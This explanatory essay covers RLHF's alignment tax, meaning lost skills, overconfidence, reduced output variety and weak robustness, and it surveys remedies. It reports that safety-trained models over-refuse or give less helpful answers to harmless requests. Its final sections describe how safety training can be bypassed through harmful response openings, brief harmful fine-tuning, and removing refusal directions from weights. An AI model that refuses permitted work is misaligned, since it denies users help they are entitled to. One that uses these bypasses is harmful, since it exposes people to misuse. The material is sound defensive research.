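Even when training is stable and the reward is accurate, the finished model may translate French worse than the model it started from. The reward covers only the responses the policy writes during training, so if no prompt asks for a translation, nothing in the objective preserves that ability. This kind of loss is the performance tax, and the 2022 claim that the tax is low was based partly on OpenAI's success in repairing it.

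### Erased skills and suppressed skills

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update that makes its chat replies more likable also changes how it reads a passage or adds up numbers. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters $\theta$, the effect on another task is approximately

$$L_{\text{other}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{other}}(\theta) + g_{\text{other}} \cdot \Delta$$

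where $g_{\text{other}}$ is the gradient of that task's loss. Take a model with only two parameters. The translation loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the preference loss has the gradient (−3, 4). A training step of size 0.01 against the preference gradient changes the parameters by (0.03, −0.04). The preference loss falls by 0.25, and the translation loss rises by 0.03. Thousands of such steps can add up to what researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

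A model that scores lower on a test after preference training may still have the skill but answer in a form the test does not accept. A simple check is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, training only suppressed the skill; otherwise, the skill is probably damaged.

Another check is to mark the answers more leniently. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, had a model copy three fields from passages written like company filings. Halfway through preference training, its accuracy, averaged over eight runs, appeared to have fallen to 61.6%. Most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". Accepting these raised accuracy to 98.8%.

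### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on standard language tasks both with and without worked examples, so their results allow the first check. In SQuAD, models answer questions about a passage. In DROP, the questions also require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The table shows results for the models with 175 billion parameters.

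| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
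| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone cut the DROP score by almost 12 points, but the loss disappeared when the prompt included examples, so the skill was intact. The model had probably learned to answer in full sentences, like those in the labelers' demonstrations, while the test's correct answers are numbers or names.

Reinforcement learning did more damage. Even with examples in the prompt, the PPO model trailed GPT-3 by 7 points on DROP, 13 on translation and 18 on SQuAD. PPO-ptx, which also trains on ordinary pretraining text, recovered most of these losses. With examples, it matched GPT-3 on SQuAD, beat it on HellaSwag, and fell short by 2 points on DROP and 3 on translation. Without examples, it recovered more than two-thirds of PPO's losses on SQuAD and translation but hardly any of the loss on DROP. Most of that DROP loss was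 already present after supervised fine-tuning and disappears with examples, so it looks like a problem of answer format that more pretraining text does not solve.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, mixing in pretraining text lowered the share of truthful and informative answers from 75% with PPO to 69% with PPO-ptx, using the standard prompt. GPT-3 scored 25%. The added text also doubled the training time. OpenAI could have used less of it, but with half as much, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. PPO-ptx therefore recovered part of the lost performance by using more compute, which is already included in the 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reported for it.

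### Why a stronger KL penalty did not help

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, would preserve old skills in their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They raised the penalty to 100 times its usual weight and based it on divergence from the original GPT-3. The model still did not recover fully on SQuAD and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. Using the pretraining term with a weight of 20 or more was enough to reverse the losses on this model.

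The penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts. It therefore limits the changes OpenAI wanted, such as following an instruction, and only indirectly affects how the model processes a SQuAD passage. The pretraining term acts directly on the kind of text from which the model learned its other skills.

Supervised training has since produced a similar result. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked mathematics problems. Its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 78 to 33, or to 34 with a KL penalty. A limit like PPO's clip kept the score at 70, with results in mathematics nearly as good as without it. But when the researchers began with a short phase of ordinary training, the score fell to 33 despite the clip. Later reinforcement learning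 on mathematics did not restore instruction following in the model that had lost it.

### The alignment bonus

Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF study had more favorable results without mixing in any pretraining text. Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless, then tested them on knowledge, common sense, trivia and word prediction. Small models did worse than before on a wide range of tests. Except on trivia, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. The researchers called this improvement an alignment bonus.

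That pattern suggests the bonus came from better use of existing skills. If RLHF had taught the models something new, they should also have improved on prompts with examples. The programming results fit this reading. RLHF modestly improved the Python coding of a 52-billion-parameter model, although the feedback contained almost no code. Adding a couple of code examples to the prompt of the model without RLHF worked slightly better. RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained faulty code, which usually leads models to write worse code.

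Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could be misleading. They also cautioned that the training data in their own comparison suited the large models better than the small ones, because crowdworkers had mostly judged responses from 52-billion-parameter models.

OpenAI's results also show that larger models do not always lose less performance. With no examples in the prompt, the models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters scored 7, 11 and 21 points lower on SQuAD after PPO, and 3, 8 and 14 points lower on DROP. The loss grew with size, even as a share of the original score. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests and training, so it is unclear why their trends run in opposite directions. Multiple-choice questions, which make up much of Anthropic's set, are less sensitive to the style of an answer than tests that compare its wording with a reference answer.

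### Replaying, averaging and projecting

Mixing in old data, as PPO-ptx does, is one of several remedies. Averaging weights is simpler. The developer takes the parameters from before and after preference training and uses a point between them:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

This needs no extra data or training, and the developer can choose $\alpha$ afterwards. Lin and colleagues found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024) that it gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than the other methods they compared.

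A third remedy changes each training step. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the gradients of a few abilities they want to protect, then remove the parts of the safety gradient that lie in those directions. In the two-parameter example, the preference gradient (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4). With the same step size, the translation loss stays unchanged and the preference loss falls by 0.16 instead of 0.25. The method also removes changes that would have improved translation.

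Sun and colleagues compared these remedies on 10,000 safety examples. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. Sun and colleagues report the following scores for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Training | Safety (StrongReject) | Instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
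| DPO, then averaged weights | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| DPO mixed with general data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with projected gradients | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Mixing in 10,000 general examples preserved ability but removed almost all of the safety gain. Averaging undid 85% of the damage to instruction following and kept 40% of the safety gain, while projection undid 87% and kept 71%. The comparison is a little unfair to averaging, because a different $\alpha$ would have given a different balance.

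The headline figure for projection, an average gain of 24.9% over the starting model, deserves some caution because it averages relative changes on ten tests. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 1.9% to 3.05%, a relative gain of 60%. That is only about one more correct answer in a hundred, but it accounts for about a quarter of the average gain.

Projection protects only the abilities the developer thinks to include. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness in a Qwen model, SimpleQA accuracy fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. Protecting truthfulness instead kept accuracy at 3.2% but lowered the IFEval score. The method needed only 100 to 200 examples per ability. In a test with supervised training, it raised the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data raised it to 4 hours 5 minutes.

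### Choosing which preferences to train on

Some preference pairs do more harm than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for three warning signs in HH-RLHF pairs. The first is that the starting model already strongly favors one response. If the label favors the same response, there is little left to learn, and if it favors the other, training has to reverse the model's existing preference. The second is a large difference in length between the two responses, which makes the gradient larger without adding information about quality. The third is wording that closely resembles general test questions, which mainly makes the preferences harder to learn.

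They divided the pairs into fifths by each sign and trained a separate model on each fifth. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the fifth with the strongest prior opinions lowered its general ability by 3.5 points and raised its preference accuracy by 1.8. Training on the fifth with the weakest opinions lowered general ability by 0.1 points and raised preference accuracy by 3.3. Preference accuracy here is the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability, so it does not measure how people would rate the model's own answers.

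Kim and colleagues then combined the three signs into one score and kept only the best 5% of the data.

| Model and preference data | Loss, all pairs | Loss, random 5% | Loss, chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), helpfulness | 5.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), harmlessness | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), helpfulness | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), harmlessness | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

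The chosen pairs raised preference accuracy at least as much as the full data in all four cases. But a random 5% of the data achieved 58% to 97% of the reduction in losses, which suggests that most of the tax came from training too long. Three passes take about 1,030 updates on all the helpfulness data and about 50 on 5% of it. Careful selection mainly helps the model learn the preferences, since it learned less from random pairs in every case.

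This remedy saves money on compute but not on labelling. Two of the three signs depend on which response the labeller preferred, so a developer has to pay for all the judgments before discarding 95% of them.

### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Forgetting also depends on how far the training text is from what the model would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues, in *RL's Razor* (2025), found that reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own samples, forgets less than supervised training that reaches the same performance on the new task, and that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. This is compatible with the small effect of OpenAI's stronger KL penalty, because a quantity can predict forgetting across many training methods without being a good way to control it within one of them.

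Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training makes these models reason less well, and called the loss a safety tax. Developers often take the safe answers used in this training from a different model.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the problem came from training on text the model hadn't written. They used s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and three public safety datasets. Before training on each dataset, they had the model rewrite the safe answers and their reasoning in its own words. They kept the original when the rewrite was too long or became commentary on the task.

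| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The untrained model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Rewriting the training text recovered most of the loss for two datasets but little for STAR-1, whose original text had done the least damage. DirectRefusal pairs its refusals with very short, fixed reasoning, so it may have taught the model to stop thinking early. That habit would suppress the model's reasoning ability, but the experiment did not use worked examples to test for this.

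The absolute scores depend on the test conditions, which limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The limit may have cut off some of s1.1-7B's answers.

These experiments applied supervised training, not preference training, after the model had learned to reason. Developers can avoid that order, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3.2 for reasoning and human preferences in one stage. They may also need much less safety data than they use. In the same study, 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests the model could already identify what to refuse.

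### How uneven the tax can be

An average over many tests can hide a severe loss on one of them. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with length-normalised DPO, which compares responses by their average log-probability per token so that length alone can't decide the comparison. The loss also rewarded the model for imitating the preferred responses, a common safeguard against forgetting. Most of the 549 training pairs favoured long, detailed answers about company filings over shorter ones that left out the figures and dates.

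Yuan measured three skills before and after training, with eight runs:

| Task | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 |
| Write a structured call to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

The loss on extraction was too small to detect, and Yuan's statistical test indicates that any change was within 5 points. The same test was inconclusive for the tool calls. Routing, or sorting requests, got much worse in every run, with final scores between 49% and 77%.

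The routing model had to answer with only a label, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Midway through training, it gave an invalid answer to one request in five, often a label it had invented, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, invalid answers had fallen to one in ten, while the share of valid but wrong labels had kept rising, from 15% early in training to 26%. Total accuracy recovered slightly, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the increase in wrong labels.

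Long answers and bare labels differ sharply in style, which may explain why routing lost the most. With only three tasks, Yuan could not separate this explanation from others. For instance, the extraction task also used many of the same companies and sections as the training data.

The correct answers also became less probable on all three tasks. For the tool calls, the average probability per token fell to about 35% of its earlier value, but accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points because the right token usually remained the most likely one. An accuracy score does not show this kind of damage until another token becomes more likely than the right one.

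### From small models to leading ones

Most recent measurements come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train them repeatedly. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, and their developers publish little about how much ability their models lose at each stage of training.

There is some evidence that preference training does less harm to the other abilities of larger models. In Sun and colleagues' tests of the Qwen2.5 family, DPO lowered the IFEval score by 6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. Supervised safety training showed no such trend, with losses of 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points at the same sizes.

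The choice of model can matter more than its size. The same DPO training lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score by 1.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's by 26. It also changed Llama's behaviour much more, raising its safety score by 41 points compared with 19 for Qwen. Two models can therefore have very different alignment taxes partly because they learned different amounts from the same data, and a fair comparison would hold the safety gain fixed.

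A large developer also has options that were unavailable in these experiments, such as adding general data at every stage, testing hundreds of abilities during training and stopping when one drops. The small-model results show how forgetting can happen and which remedies are worth trying, but they are weak evidence of how much ability a current leading model has lost.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them should be right. Accuracy scores don't measure calibration. The best-known example of a model losing calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 points after post-training.

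The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how preference training can make a model overconfident. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the alternative 40%, and on questions like this the more probable answer is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer one point higher, and the penalty's weight is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(1/0.5), or e², which raises them from 1.5 to about 11 and the probability to about 92%. The model still favors the same answer, which is still right 60% of the time, but its confidence is now about 32 percentage points too high.

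Information about how likely an answer is to be correct may still be recoverable after preference training. A developer who knows that 92% confidence now corresponds to 60% accuracy can correct the figure afterwards, but users who see only a confident sentence can't make that correction.

InstructGPT showed a related effect on pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes. When told to be respectful, it became more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotyped. RLHF also narrows the range of a model's answers, which makes some older tests unreliable. Bai and colleagues' models were over ten times less likely than ordinary language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so too few such answers remained to measure gender bias this way.

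### Refusing harmless requests

Preference training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. One cause is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on only one of the two kinds of data, the models did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on harmlessness data tends to give the less helpful response a higher score.

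The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller for larger reward models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. More capable models can more easily tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, so this part of the alignment tax may shrink as models improve.

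Counting refusals misses some of the loss in helpfulness. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with altered copies that had largely lost the tendency to refuse. To make such a copy, a researcher finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. An AI judge chose the more helpful of the two responses to requests that were harmless but sounded sensitive. The safety cost is how often the judge chose the altered copy's response.

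On the hardest set of requests, refusals explained most of the loss in helpfulness. On the other two sets, the original models refused only slightly more often than the copies, but their answers were often less helpful. When both models answered, the judge most often pointed to missing practical steps or narrower coverage. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese who checked a sample picked the same winner as the judge in 88–93% of cases where neither they nor the judge called a tie.

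The safety cost also differed between languages when Yoon and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, it was higher in these languages than in English, while for Llama 3.3 the differences were smaller. Protection from harmful requests also improved less in many of these languages. Even in Chinese, where protection was about as good as in English, the safety cost was usually higher.

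Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with a safety penalty of 57% in English and an average of 48% in four other languages. The lower penalty appeared in languages where the safety training often failed to take effect. To check whether the altered copies had caused this pattern, the researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The versions differed only in whether 20,000 of their 80,000 examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The safety penalty was 58% in English and averaged 42% in the same four languages. A low penalty can therefore mean either that a model is well balanced or that its safeguards are not working, and only a separate test on harmful requests can distinguish the two.

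### Is the tax negative?

Some researchers argue that RLHF has no overall downside because it makes the product better, as labelers' preference for InstructGPT suggests. If large models also lose nothing on ability tests, developers have reason to use RLHF even if they don't care about safety. Bai and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2022 and saw little reason to release a model without alignment training.

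Critics can answer that RLHF improves how good a model's output looks more than how good it is. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness hardly changed. A market that rewards approval would also reward this kind of change. The alignment tax would then be real, but it would reach users later, through errors they failed to notice.

This objection does not fit all the evidence, because InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3 on tasks where labelers could check its answers against the prompt. How much of the improvement is real therefore depends on how much of the work raters can check, and they can check less as tasks get harder.

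The commercial argument also covers only part of alignment. Customers gain from a model that follows instructions, but they gain little from a refusal that protects someone else, and an unnecessary refusal makes the product worse for them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first, so its success with customers is evidence that helpfulness training has a negative tax. The large losses in the experiments by Sun, Xie and their colleagues came from safety training. A developer under competitive pressure would keep helpfulness training in any case and might cut back on safety training.

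### Aligning a model during pretraining

If forgetting comes from changing a finished model, a developer might avoid it by shaping the model's behaviour during pretraining. The simplest way is to remove harmful text from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Ngo and colleagues did this. The resulting models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language, so filtering also has an alignment tax.

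Korbak and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), kept undesirable text in the pretraining data but labelled it. An automatic scorer marked each passage as good or bad, and the model learned to predict text given the mark. In use, the prompt begins with the mark for good text. This method reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and largely preserved performance on other tasks. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. However, the models had only about 124 million parameters, and automated scorers, not people, provided the feedback.

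*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models with 6.9 billion parameters learn how AI systems behave partly from training text about them. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened during later training but did not disappear, and the reported drop in general benchmark scores was small.

Mistakes in pretraining are expensive to fix. OpenAI could rerun InstructGPT's fine-tuning cheaply, but a developer that regrets how it marked its pretraining data may have to start pretraining again. These pretraining methods could reduce how much preference training has to change, but they do not replace it, because a pretrained model still needs to learn to follow instructions.

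## How far the trained behaviour holds outside its training data

InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, nearly all in English. Nobody can collect feedback on everything users will ask for, so RLHF is a low-tax technique only if the behaviour it trains carries over to requests outside the training data.

"Robust" can mean that the trained behaviour pleases people who didn't label the training data, that it extends to unfamiliar tasks, that it withstands users who try to break it, or that it continues when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps with little supervision. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

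### New raters

Labelers who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT's outputs about as much as the training labelers did. To test whether the reward model could also predict new labelers' choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained it on the judgments of four and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6% for the fifth group and 72.4% for the training groups. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model kept almost nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing, and little of what it had learned was specific to particular labelers.

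Both tests report averages, which can hide a group that strongly objects to a few answers. Suppose some users share the labelers' preferences on 90% of prompts but reject every InstructGPT answer on the other 10%. They would prefer InstructGPT about 77% of the time overall instead of 85%, which still looks like broad approval. Ouyang and colleagues wanted more research on wider groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

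### New requests, languages and tasks

OpenAI's main test used prompts that customers had written for an earlier InstructGPT model. It also ran a slightly harder test, using prompts written for plain GPT-3. Labelers' preferences hardly changed between the two sets of prompts, although the larger PPO-ptx models did a little worse on the GPT-3 prompts.

The evidence on other languages and on code consists of selected examples. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. However, InstructGPT often answered in English when the request was in another language. When asked what a list does in a short program, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice answers and InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate these behaviours but did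 not pick the best outputs, and they did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeds.

GPT-3 could do both tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered the question about code correctly about half the time. The skills therefore came from pretraining, and RLHF mainly extended the tendency to follow instructions to these tasks.

InstructGPT's habit of following instructions also carried over to requests it should have challenged. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them. The model also did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as ten films from the 1930s set in France.

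### Truthfulness and toxicity

InstructGPT still invented facts in 21% of its answers, down from 41% with GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on customers' tasks that resemble the training data.

TruthfulQA's questions, which are about common misconceptions, are further from what customers asked. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on them without any instruction to be truthful, except at the smallest size, where the PPO-ptx model did slightly worse. The gain was only slightly smaller on questions that the test's designers had not chosen to trip up GPT-3. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the PPO models tended to do so rather than confidently state a falsehood. GPT-3 was worse at this.

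InstructGPT produced 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 only when it was prompted to be respectful, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when it was prompted to write toxic text. It had apparently learned to follow instructions rather than to avoid toxicity, which makes it more useful than GPT-3 to a hostile user.

The supervised model was the least toxic of OpenAI's models, but labelers liked its continuations least and rated them worst at following on from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be writing very short or broken responses, and a model can score low on toxicity by writing little.

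### Does RLHF generalise better than imitation?

RLHF is more complex than supervised fine-tuning, so it is only worth using if it has some advantage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models on AlpacaEval (a mixture of requests from other datasets) and on a harder set of requests with several steps that often built on one another. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

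"Generalises better" can mean that a model scores higher on new inputs or that its score drops less between familiar inputs and new ones. Suppose an RLHF model wins 70% of comparisons on familiar inputs and 60% on new ones, while a supervised model wins 50% and 40%. The RLHF model scores higher on the new inputs, but both win rates drop by ten points, so it generalises better only in the first sense.

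Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on every test set, but it did not always lose less on unfamiliar data. Both kinds of model lost about the same amount between Reddit posts and news articles, and both generalised about equally well to AlpacaEval. The RLHF model lost much less only on the multi-step requests. In a direct comparison, RLHF had a slight edge on AlpacaEval, where its win rate over the supervised model was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar requests. The evidence that RLHF copes better with change therefore comes largely from one difficult test set, though chatbot users probably do send many requests unlike anything in the training data.

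The reward model generalised well from Reddit to news summaries. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.6%, but people also agree with one another less about news summaries, which may account for the whole drop. Using this reward model to select the best of 16 outputs from the supervised model beat RLHF on summaries, though not on instructions.

Later studies have strengthened the case for supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of its apparent weakness at generalising to training data that repeats the same prompt wording. Supervised models trained on varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning on the study's decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simplified model that supervised training generalises to new problems if the methods needed to solve them are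 common enough in the training data. The choice of examples may matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

Coverage also limits the theoretical guarantees for RLHF. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples, so four times the data would halve the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features. The second condition is unlikely to hold for new kinds of task or for prompts designed to be unlike the training data.

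### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF made outputs less varied. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logical content. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than supervised ones. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests that the model tended towards one style regardless of the post. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following also showed none, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

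The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how variety can disappear. Kirk and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05. If two summaries are equally likely at first and the reward model scores one just 0.1 points higher, the formula multiplies that summary's relative odds by $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. Its share rises from 50% to 88%, even if readers would find the two equally good. The formula implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues tried one, both quality and variety fell, so real training runs can evidently behave quite differently from the ideal solution.

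*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of output diversity through each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released a version that reasons before answering (Think), one that answers directly (Instruct) and several that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL-Zero). The table shows changes in variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, in percentage points with the pretrained model's level set at 100%.

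| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised training caused most of the loss of variety. The Think model learned from the reasoning of only two other models, which probably explains its larger early loss. The Instruct model started from the supervised Think model and regained some variety by training on more sources, then lost much of it again during DPO, the stage that uses preferences. The reinforcement learning stage of both models rewarded answers that a program can check, so the small changes in variety at that stage are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning on human preferences.

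*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that outputs were already very similar after supervised training, and argues that this tendency is latent in pretrained models and that later training reveals and amplifies it. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a supervised model, so their result is still evidence that RLHF reduces diversity further. But RLHF is not the only cause of the similarity, or always the main one.

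Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, and losing that does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the drop remained. On the instruction-following test IFEval, 83% remained, which means most of the variety lost there was among valid answers.

The drop is also easy to miss, because on some tasks the models' vocabulary became more varied while the meaning of their outputs became less varied. In creative writing, 16 stories from the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 from the finished models. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, so someone who reads only one story gets a better one, even though many users who ask for a story will get very similar ones.

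Less variety also makes extra samples less useful for recovering lost performance. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds 87% of the time, but the chance stays near 40% if all four are essentially the same answer. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore variety and often lowered accuracy, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers have to address the problem in training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning meant to keep outputs both varied and good.

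### Safety training that stops after the first few words

A model can behave well in almost every normal conversation and still be easy to misuse, because hostile users search for the inputs on which its training fails.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason for this in open models of the time. A safety-trained Llama 2 model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of such requests. When the researchers started its replies with the first few words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The model had already learned in pretraining how a text that starts with a refusal usually continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing only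 the opening.

Qi and colleagues compared a model's next-token probabilities before and after safety training at each position in a harmful answer. The KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. So if a hostile user gets a response past its opening without a refusal, the model's later probabilities are close to those it had before safety training. They argue that this weakness helps explain why several seemingly unrelated attacks worked.

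Neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF does much to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example responses for fine-tuning don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward model scores responses that the policy itself writes, so as the policy gets better at refusing immediately, it gets fewer chances to learn how to recover from a bad start. If it refuses at once in 99.9% of cases, only 10 of 10,000 sampled responses can teach it anything about recovering.

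Later fine-tuning can also undo safety training. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a few updates on harmful examples made a safety-trained model comply with most harmful requests, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Earlier studies found that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't control what others do with them. Removing the trained behaviour also takes far less data and compute than training it.

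Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding training examples in which a response starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal. They also made the safety training last longer by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order of the training material. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

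*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some hope that models already have the knowledge they need to stop partway through a harmful response. Deep into such a response, a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless content, and more clearly as the response gets longer. The signal is strongest at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn and weak in the text the model is writing. Models can register harm without stopping, but a developer might use this signal to make them stop.

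### Measuring resistance in 2026

Qi and colleagues studied models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence of how well a leading model of 2026 resists hostile users. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found that RLHF and related methods produce models that seem helpful, harmless and honest in many standard interactions. The models' apparent robustness under attack depends on what the attacker may do, how many attempts are allowed, which defences are active and who judges success. Developers make these choices differently, and Ulurmak and Kurban found no common standard covering them all, which makes newer figures hard to compare.

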